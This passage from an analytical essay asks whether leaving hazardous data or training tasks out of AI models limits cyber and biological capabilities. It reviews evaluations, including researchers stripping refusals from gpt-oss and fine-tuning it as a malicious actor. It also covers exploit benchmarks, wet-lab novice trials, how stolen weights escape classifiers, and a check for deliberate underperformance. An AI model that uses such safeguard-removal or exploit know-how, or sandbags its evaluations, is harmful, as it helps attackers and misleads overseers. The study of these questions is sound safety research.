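Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals as part of a larger test of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make the model as good as they could at biology and, separately, at cybersecurity.

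For biology, the model practised answering questions with a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. The model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite training data made for that task. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others.

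So the biology training mostly drew out knowledge the model already had and improved its access to more. This is expected for a hazard limited largely by facts, and it supports the earlier conclusion that retrieval can undo much of what a filter does. The model remained weak in the more practical part of the subject, where training helped less than Wallace and colleagues had hoped.

The finding that filtering did little in gpt-oss comes from the same study, and the study's design partly explains it. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and also roughly halved several general biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without this halving, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, so the comparison is weak evidence about removing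 a subject altogether. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might have made gpt-oss more capable.

For cybersecurity, the model was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a longer sequence of steps, every model tested scored 0% unless it received hints.

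Removing refusals and using a browser had helped in biology, but neither was useful in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. In 74% of cases the trained model didn't try to use the browser, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

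Practice in hacking hardly improved the model's hacking, but this is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it first appears. Before the experiment, gpt-oss had already had extensive practice at using tools and completing long tasks, so the experiment measured only what a small amount of specialised practice added. The 264 challenges also included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model would have learned little from practising in the simulated networks, since it never succeeded there without hints.

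The failures also suggest a reading that weakens premise 5 more than premise 4. If hacking takes patience and competence with tools more than specialised attack techniques, a model's hacking ability does come largely from practice, but the same practice makes it a useful programmer. Leaving the cybersecurity tasks out of training wouldn't remove much of that ability.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could replace training. They extrapolated from their results that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts on their own copy of a program, but the risk of detection would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The ability to succeed after many attempts is the kind of latent ability that Yue and colleagues described, and leaving out the final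 round of practice wouldn't have removed it.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That conclusion applies to a model from August 2025 and to practice added at the end of training. Stronger models might gain much more from the same practice. Anthropic has since run a more direct experiment, leaving cyber tasks out of a model's training.

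## What happens when cyber tasks are left out of training

The proposal's fifth premise is that developers can separate hazardous practice from useful practice. Anthropic has tried to do this with three Claude models, Opus 4.7 (released in April 2026), Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 (released in July 2026). By Opus 5, the models had become much better at both programming and hacking, although Opus 5 was still well behind Anthropic's strongest model at turning software flaws into working exploits.

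### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the announcement of the first of these models, mentions experiments during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, which means lowering them without lowering its other abilities. It doesn't give the result or the method, so Anthropic may have left out tasks, changed the rewards or removed text.

Two test results give some idea of the effect, but they conflict. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a rough description of each. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 74%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Opus 4.7 was notably better at difficult software engineering, so we would normally expect it to score higher on CyberGym too.

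The other result comes from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which had Anthropic's models try to steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Opus 4.7 broke one contract that no other Claude model broke except the far stronger Mythos Preview, so whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7 didn't stop all progress.

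Anthropic's account is more specific for the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training both models on cyber tasks. Opus 5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) says only that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks. This weaker wording would allow for some security work within ordinary coding practice, such as fixing a bug that happens to be a vulnerability.

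Neither statement specifies whether the omission covered worked examples and pretraining text or only reinforcement learning tasks. Opus 5's training data included text generated by other models, so the model could have learned some techniques by imitation. The cyber chapter of Opus 4.8's own system card doesn't mention an omission, and outsiders can't check.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

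Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which it had made available to a small number of trusted partners in June 2026. Four of the tests have published scores for all three models:

- **OSS-Fuzz**, Anthropic's own test, gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source software and asks it to find a flaw without any clues, then turn that flaw into an exploit.
- **Firefox 147** gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the browser and asks for a working exploit, in 250 attempts.
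- **ExploitBench** asks for exploits of 41 known flaws, since repaired, in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. With five attempts at each flaw under two sets of conditions, there are 410 attempts.
- **CyScenarioBench**, made by the company Irregular, asks the model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages on a simulated network, with monitoring software and simulated employees.

Anthropic turned off its safeguards for these tests, so the classifiers that normally block such work didn't lower the scores.

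| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The last column is the share of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 covered. For Firefox, it is

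$$\frac{52.4 - 8.8}{88.4 - 8.8} = \frac{43.6}{79.6} \approx 0.55$$

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the most informative because Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of training for both. Complete exploits on ExploitBench still rose from 2 to 99 in one generation, and by Anthropic's account the increase didn't come from deliberately training the model to write exploits.

Opus 5 still trails Mythos 5 mainly in completing exploits. The Firefox test gives half marks for gaining some control over the program without completing the exploit. Opus 4.8 got at least that far in 172 of its 250 attempts, Opus 5 in 218 and Mythos 5 in 225. Opus 4.8 completed the exploit in 13% of those attempts, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

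A plausible reason is that programmers spend much of their time reading code and tracing crashes, so a model that practises ordinary programming also practises most of what it needs to find flaws. But programmers rarely have to combine several small footholds to get past defences built to stop them. When Cheng and colleagues compared models on ExploitBench, all of them could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the protected area where the engine runs web code.

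In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee wrote that the model had no public information on the technique. This is good evidence that exploit development depends on skill, since a text filter can't remove a technique nobody has published.

The percentages in the last column are less precise than they look. The 99% for finding flaws may partly reflect a ceiling, because Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all succeeded on 76% to 80% of targets. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 produced only 17 complete OSS-Fuzz exploits between them, split 4 to 13. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

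CyScenarioBench is even less reliable. Anthropic used only nine of its challenges, so going from never solving one challenge to always solving it would raise a model's score by 11 percentage points, more than Opus 5's 9.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. Scores also depend on which challenges are chosen, since Epoch AI lists earlier scores of 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

How much of the gap Opus 5 closed also depends on the unit of measurement. ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 steps and awards a flag for each. In the version that prompts the model to keep trying, Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap when measured by the average number of flags, rather than 75%. On ExploitGym, another test of exploiting known flaws, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 when each attempt can last up to two hours.

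### Did the Mythos models practise on cyber tasks?

We can learn about the value of practice from the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 only if Mythos 5 had practice that Opus 5 lacked, and it isn't clear that it did.

When Anthropic previewed the first Mythos model in April 2026, its security researchers called the model's hacking ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Rathod, 2026, *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*). Rathod takes this to mean that nobody had explicitly trained the model to hack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks.

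Anthropic's account contradicts the guess in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that the jump came from reinforcement learning on attack and defence, which was the clearest case for premise 4. If the account is right, the best-known example of a dangerous skill in a language model arose without targeted practice. It could still have come from more general practice, since models get better at coding and autonomous work partly through reinforcement learning.

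In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced a full exploit in 70.8% of its Firefox attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. If neither model was trained on cyber tasks, leaving those tasks out can't explain why Opus 4.8 scored so much lower.

A model that was "not explicitly trained" on cyber tasks may still have practised them. A large collection of coding tasks could easily include some security exercises, even if nobody chose them to make the model a better hacker. Anthropic also announced that it had avoided cyber tasks for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which suggests that its models would otherwise have practised on some, though this is only an inference from the wording.

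Less public information is available about Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the model's training data in general terms, as web text, other datasets and model-generated material, without mentioning whether cyber tasks were included.

| Model | What is known about cyber training |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No explicit training, according to reports of Anthropic's April statement |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic experimented with reducing cyber ability, by an undisclosed method |
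| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic intentionally avoided cyber tasks |
| Mythos 5 | The general description of its training data doesn't mention cyber tasks |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic intentionally avoided cyber tasks |

If Mythos 5 did practise on cyber tasks, leaving them out of Opus 5's training could account for at most the whole gap between the two models, provided Mythos 5's other advantages didn't make it worse at hacking. That gap is 36 percentage points on the Firefox test, where Opus 5 gained 43.6 points over Opus 4.8 without such practice. Even if the omission accounts for the whole gap, general progress in a single generation added more than the omission held back on three of the five measures in the first table. The exceptions are complete OSS-Fuzz exploits, where Opus 5 gained 4 and still trails Mythos 5 by 9, and CyScenarioBench, where it gained 9.3 points and still trails by 13.3.

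### Differences in size and general strength

Mythos 5 may simply be a larger and stronger model than Opus 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 with more safeguards added, and Anthropic charges twice as much for it as for Opus 5. Larger models cost more to run, so the higher price suggests a larger model, though price is only a rough guide to size. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes part of Opus 5's lag in hacking to leaving cyber tasks out of training, so size could explain the rest.

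One way to separate the two explanations is to compare the models on difficult tasks unrelated to security. If Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by a similar amount there, its lag in exploit development needs no special explanation. Anthropic gave both models tasks from AI research and engineering. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 at speeding up code, training a simulated four-legged robot, and the harder version of a task about making language-model training faster. It was nearly level on the easier version and clearly behind on a forecasting task.

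It was also behind on a compiler task, where it passed 80.9% of the complex tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3%. Opus 4.7 had passed 70.4%. The same calculation as before, with Opus 4.7 as the starting point, gives

$$\frac{80.9 - 70.4}{85.3 - 70.4} = \frac{10.5}{14.9} \approx 0.70$$

That is close to the figure for ExploitBench, and there is no reason to think Anthropic left compiler tasks out of training. Evidently, a new model can trail on a particular task for reasons other than having that task left out of its training.

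Still, Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 across the engineering tasks as a whole but worse on every measure of complete exploits, so exploit development seems to be a specific weakness of Opus 5. The lack of practice on cyber tasks could well be the cause, but so could something about larger models that helps more with exploits than with ordinary engineering.

Biology is another reason for caution about attributing the cyber gap to the omitted training tasks. Anthropic's announcement describes Opus 5 as behind Mythos 5 in both biology research and offensive cybersecurity, but mentions leaving out training tasks only for cyber. If Opus 5 was trained on biology tasks as usual and still fell behind, a difference in general capability would be the more natural explanation for at least part of both gaps.

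Reluctance could also be a factor. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in Anthropic's behavioural tests. If the version that took the cyber tests had kept some of that reluctance, it might have abandoned exploits it could have finished. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of Opus 5 deliberately underperforming, so any effect was probably small.

The practice test compares two models that differ only in whether they practised on cyber tasks. It would show the effect of leaving those tasks out of training, but Anthropic hasn't published one for these models.

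### Attacks on simulated networks

Anthropic gave an early version of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI tested it on three simulated networks and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. These findings, which Anthropic published in the system card, differ from the benchmark results.

The first network imitates a business network. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a rate comparable to that of the two Mythos models. The second is similar but has basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed the attack on this network. Opus 5 got one step further than any model before it, reaching step 22 of 23, but on average completed fewer steps than either Mythos model.

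The third network imitates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not complete it, but finished more steps on average than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 does better on most other hacking tests, so this ranking suggests that results on a single network can depend heavily on chance or on its details.

AISI's networks may test different abilities from the exploit benchmarks. They contain weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model has to find these and chain them together over many steps, which takes planning and persistence more than skill at writing difficult exploits. A model could therefore do well on AISI's networks and still trail on Firefox.

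This explanation doesn't easily account for Opus 5 doing much worse than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks in several stages. One possible reason is that CyScenarioBench has defences that respond, while AISI's simulations record suspicious activity but nobody acts on it. It's also possible that the two sets of results don't conflict. A model that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so models with "similar" results could differ quite a lot in ability.

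AISI judges that Opus 5 can attack small business networks with weak security once it has access to them, so leaving cyber tasks out of training doesn't appear to have kept that ability out of the model. It may have helped limit the model's ability to develop difficult exploits. Both can be true because some cyber skills overlap more with ordinary programming than others.

### Cyber ability as a by-product

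AISI had already seen a similar pattern in another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a business network from start to finish. It also did slightly better than Mythos Preview on separate expert-level tasks. AISI saw this as part of a trend in which models increasingly gain hacking ability as a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy, without being explicitly trained for it.

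GPT-5.5 probably wasn't quite as capable as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and several tests were too easy to separate the strongest models. On newer, harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at developing exploits.

AISI's broader point doesn't depend on an exact tie. But when hacking scores rise along with programming scores, an outside tester can't tell from the scores alone which tasks a company used in training. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are more useful evidence because their developer has stated what it left out of training.

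A model's hacking ability could plausibly improve even when cyber tasks are left out of training, because a developer who wants a better programming assistant will try hard to fix general weaknesses like the ones that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as much stronger at checking its work and trying again until it succeeds, which is as useful for an attack as for fixing a bug.

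Much of the practice that builds both useful and hazardous skills therefore comes from long programming tasks unrelated to hacking, which a developer couldn't pick out by topic. To remove the hacking skill that comes from these tasks, Anthropic would have had to give up much of what customers pay for.

### What the omission cost and what it gained

Leaving out cyber tasks seems to have done very little damage to Opus 5's useful skills. The model more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, and Anthropic reports that it surpassed every other model there. Nobody can rule out a small loss without comparing Opus 5 to an otherwise identical model that had practised on cyber tasks. Premise 5 could have failed if leaving out hazardous practice damaged useful skills, but there is no sign of that here. The more serious problem for the premise is that useful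 practice builds much of the hazardous skill anyway.

Opus 5's mix of abilities also suits defenders fairly well. People who maintain software need to find its flaws, and Opus 5 is almost as good at that as Mythos 5. Attackers also need to write exploits, and Opus 5 is further behind Mythos 5 at that. But exploits are useful to defenders too, because writing one is a good way to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms for the companies that used it. A model that is worse at writing exploits may leave its users with more reports to check by hand.

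At best, leaving out cyber tasks gained time. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release but gave its partners access on 7 April 2026. Opus 5 went on general release about three and a half months later, on 24 July.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 12 | 4 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 70.8% | 52.4% |
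| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 9.90 | 10.14 |

After three and a half months, Opus 5, a model without cyber training, had caught up with Mythos Preview at finding flaws and on ExploitBench's average score. It was still behind on Firefox and on complete OSS-Fuzz exploits. Opus 5's small lead on ExploitBench means little because Anthropic ran three trials per flaw for Mythos Preview and five for Opus 5.

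Epoch AI provides a rough benchmark for how fast this is. It combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. On that estimate, an ordinary leading model would catch up with Mythos Preview in about November 2026. Opus 5 had partly caught up by July, so leaving cyber tasks out of its training doesn't seem to have held it far below the trend.

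In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model so far, with advances in coding and problem-solving. If hacking ability grows with general coding ability, then since its release Opus 5 has probably fallen further behind the strongest model at hacking.

Delaying one company's models also helps less if other companies don't hold back. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

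Anthropic relies on classifiers to prevent misuse, not on leaving cyber tasks out of training. Opus 5 has cyber classifiers similar to Fable 5's, which let ordinary users look for flaws in source code but block them from generating exploits. Classifiers can affect what users get far more than leaving out the tasks does. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and the model made no progress in any of the Firefox attempts.

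A thief who took the weights would leave the classifiers behind, and only then would the missing practice matter much. Even so, the thief could make up for some of it by trying repeatedly. If every Firefox attempt by Opus 5 had an independent 52.4% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.524)^3 \approx 0.89$$

which is about the same as Mythos 5's success rate in one attempt. Opus 4.8, at 8.8%, would need 24 attempts. The real numbers would be higher, because some of the crashes are harder to exploit than others and a model that fails on a hard one will often fail again. The thief could also supply the missing practice by training the model further on security exercises. Nobody has published how much of that training Opus 5 would need to match Mythos 5.

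## Laboratory biology, where facts and practical know-how combine

Biology is the proposal's standard example of a hazard that depends on facts. The filtering experiments seemed to support this, but they mostly tested models with written questions. Misusing biology also requires working with living material in a laboratory, and someone who had read every relevant textbook might still fail at that.

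### Instructions that weren't enough

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. It is close to what Ryle called knowing how. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that past weapons programmes struggled mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge and couldn't fit the stages of the work together, not because they lacked technology. Kathleen Vogel, who has worked with her on the subject, makes a similar case.

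Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence comes from two weapons that Soviet scientists designed in Russia and sent to other sites for production. The factories received samples and extensive written instructions but couldn't make either weapon until the designers came to help. At a factory in Kazakhstan, production took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only by working alongside the visiting scientists, and then needed three more years of testing to adapt the procedure to local equipment, skills and conditions.

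Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that a particular habit of theirs matters, and some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. On this view, a chatbot can't supply what is missing, because even correct advice is only more written instruction, and a beginner can't tell when the advice is wrong.

The Soviet history is good evidence that detailed instructions can fail even in a professional factory. It is weaker evidence about a small group today, because those factories were trying to produce weapons in quantity and had nobody to ask until the designers arrived.

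### Which skills can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that language models can put into words much of what a technical project requires. They point to a Norwegian extremist who made explosives through complex chemistry. The comparison is loose because making explosives doesn't involve keeping organisms alive. Revill and Jefferson describe how information technology had already weakened the barrier before language models existed, by eroding some kinds of tacit knowledge.

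A more detailed reply comes from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating every laboratory skill as one barrier. They estimate how long a beginner would need to learn each kind:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
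| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These figures are judgements from experience, not measurements, but their order is plausible. Thousands of school and university students learn the first few skills every year.

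Much of the disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project requires. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to harm requires only the basic ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the whole development of a weapon, including production at scale, and each stage requires different expertise. Both could be right, since they are describing different projects.

Language models could matter most in the middle of the table. A student whose experiment fails usually asks a supervisor who has seen the same failure before. If anyone has written that advice down, it may be in a model's training text.

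### Testing troubleshooting on paper

Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure this sort of practical knowledge. According to SecureBio, its 322 questions cover fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge, and focus on working out why an experiment went wrong. Some questions include images. The test leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

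The model has to pick every correct statement from a list. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP.

| Model | Release or test date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 28% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 54% |

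The first three scores come from a third-party tracker, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the others from SecureBio's testing, so small differences may not be meaningful. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test, although the experts often answered only some of the questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports the same result for the newer model.

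Open-weight models have reached this level too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a version of the test with 107 text-only questions. Experts averaged 21.1%, while Beam scored 52%.

The question format explains much of the surprisingly low expert score. If every question has five statements and a person judges each one independently, someone who is right about 73% of statements would answer only $0.73^5 \approx 21\%$ of questions correctly, and someone who is right about 88% would answer about 53%. The models are still ahead, but by less on individual statements than in the headline scores.

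Older results also depended on the question format. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, all the models it tested beat the average human score on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI also removed the answer options from 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, so the models had to explain the fix themselves. All of them scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

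The Virology Capabilities Test was also unusual because it stayed difficult. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached the maximum score on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. But even when a question is hard, the expert who wrote it has already noticed what went wrong and described it in the right terms, which a beginner may be unable to do.

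### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do the physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model parts of a virology project. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions and could repeat a task as often as they liked.

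Four of the 77 people with access to a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So access made no detectable difference to the main result.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

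The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. But people with models got further through the work, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

In the internet group, 55.3% of people managed to keep cells alive. In the group with models, 68.8% did, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Keeping cells alive was supposed to be a clear example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, so these results support the view of Jia and colleagues that beginners can pick up basic skills fairly quickly.

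Other findings favour the older view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text does. The trial also left out much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers difficult, because the laboratory was fully equipped and nobody had to turn the separate tasks into a complete project.

Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

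### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The group with models did slightly worse than the internet group at finishing one task, assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble the DNA by hand.

At first, the problem seemed to be the manual work. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 had requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many had requested the right components along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had the right components and the right method in their final attempt. The overall success rate therefore splits into two parts:

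$$\frac{12}{60} = \frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} \approx 0.48 \times 0.41 \approx 0.20$$

So choosing correctly was about as hard as working correctly. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice about the choice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. Even with better advice about the choice, people would still have to do the manual work.

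The mistakes don't fit a purely factual hazard either, because participants already had the DNA sequences and needed the model to analyse them correctly. Filtering out text about dangerous viruses would probably have made little difference to how well the model analysed the sequences.

### The model's skill and the user's

Filtering and reinforcement learning change only the model, but the harm depends on what a person can do with it, which can differ considerably from what the model can do alone. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. Models working alone often did better still, so the beginners were not getting the best results the models could produce.

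Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

The trial also gives a rough upper limit on what a filter could have achieved, because a filter can't remove more help than the model provides. In 2025, that help was probably modest for beginners doing lab work.

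Unlike a beginner, an experienced biologist can ask precise questions, spot bad answers and do the manual work. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol meaningfully helped experts on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. A trial with beginners can't measure this kind of uplift. It may also be harder to prevent by filtering training text, because an expert already knows some of the facts that the model would lack.

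### What a text filter could remove

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on laboratory skill, points out that researchers published instructions for most of the relevant techniques decades ago. A developer can find specialised papers with a keyword list, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Advice about failed experiments is much more scattered, because contamination and poor yields are problems in every biology laboratory and people discuss them in student guides, manuals and forum posts about harmless work.

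A narrow filter would keep nearly all of that text. A filter broad enough to catch it would also remove much of ordinary biology, the loss that deterred Anthropic. The model couldn't have read know-how that nobody has written down.

Filtering is most likely to work on advice that falls between these extremes, applying mainly to dangerous work and appearing in relatively few places. The Virology Capabilities Test would be a reasonable way to measure the effect because it excludes general methods, but nobody seems to have published scores for filtered and unfiltered models that are otherwise identical. O'Brien and colleagues' models were probably too weak to do well on the test even without filtering.

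The debate about tacit knowledge gives little reason to rely on a narrow filter, whichever side is right. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view implies that the published facts were never the main obstacle. Her critics think a model can teach much of the practical knowledge, but the model learned that knowledge largely from text the filter leaves in. A filter can still be useful if it removes a specialised fact that the project can't do without.

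### Practice that needs a laboratory

Reinforcement learning could improve a model's troubleshooting without any dangerous material, because the model can practise the same diagnostic skills on harmless experiments. The rate of improvement depends on how quickly someone can grade its attempts.

Some laboratory work is done on a computer, where a program can grade it. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three such tasks, on which every model tested beat the median expert. Two models earned perfect scores every time for writing code to control a laboratory robot.

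When success depends on a physical result, someone has to run the experiment. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to carry out. The project had a harmless aim, which was to make a protein more cheaply. GPT-5 cut the cost by 40%, but this took 36,000 reactions in six rounds over six months, and it could revise its designs only between rounds.

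By comparison, Reflection AI's model Beam produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. Taking six months as 26 weeks, the ratio of the weekly rates is

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 / 4}{36{,}000 / 26} \approx 18{,}000$$

This is only a rough guide to the difference, because a reaction isn't the same as an attempt at a programming task. The robotic laboratory's case was also an easy one, because its reactions didn't involve living cells, which take time to grow.

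The project also doesn't show how much GPT-5 learned from the results. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) explains that people chose the goal and set the limits of the experiments. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained internet access and tools for analysing data, but the team switched to better materials at the same time.

Developers can avoid some of the delay by reusing old experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks based on the records of real laboratories. The model is given the evidence available at a certain point and chooses the next experiment. Its choice is marked on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

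One-sentence hints showed that the models already had the relevant knowledge but lacked the judgement to use it, so this part of laboratory work looks more skill-bound than knowledge-bound. The test is small, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the only good one. But similar records could supply practice tasks that a computer can mark in minutes.

Leaving such practice out of training might keep a model from becoming a better troubleshooter, but scientists want that ability and companies are trying to improve it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in reading raw results, designed to reflect the failed experiments and ambiguous images of routine lab work. A developer could leave out tasks about dangerous viruses, but a model that learns to diagnose failures in harmless experiments could probably apply much of that skill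 to work with those viruses, just as ordinary programming practice helps with hacking.

Slow feedback also hinders attackers, but automated laboratories could shorten the wait and reduce the need for manual skill. In the GPT-5 project, people did little by hand beyond preparing, loading and unloading materials. Someone without practical experience would still need access to such a laboratory, and its operator could check the experiments they ordered and refuse to run them.

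## Three further mixed cases: software flaws, biological design models and persuasion

Software exploitation, biological design models and persuasion are even harder to classify as knowledge-bound or skill-bound than laboratory work is. Hacking takes skill, but hackers also draw on a large published literature. Models of proteins and genomes don't learn stated facts, yet their developers guard against misuse mainly by leaving data out of training. Models persuade better when a reward is used to select the most convincing replies, but they seem to persuade largely through factual claims.

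### Filtering out security text

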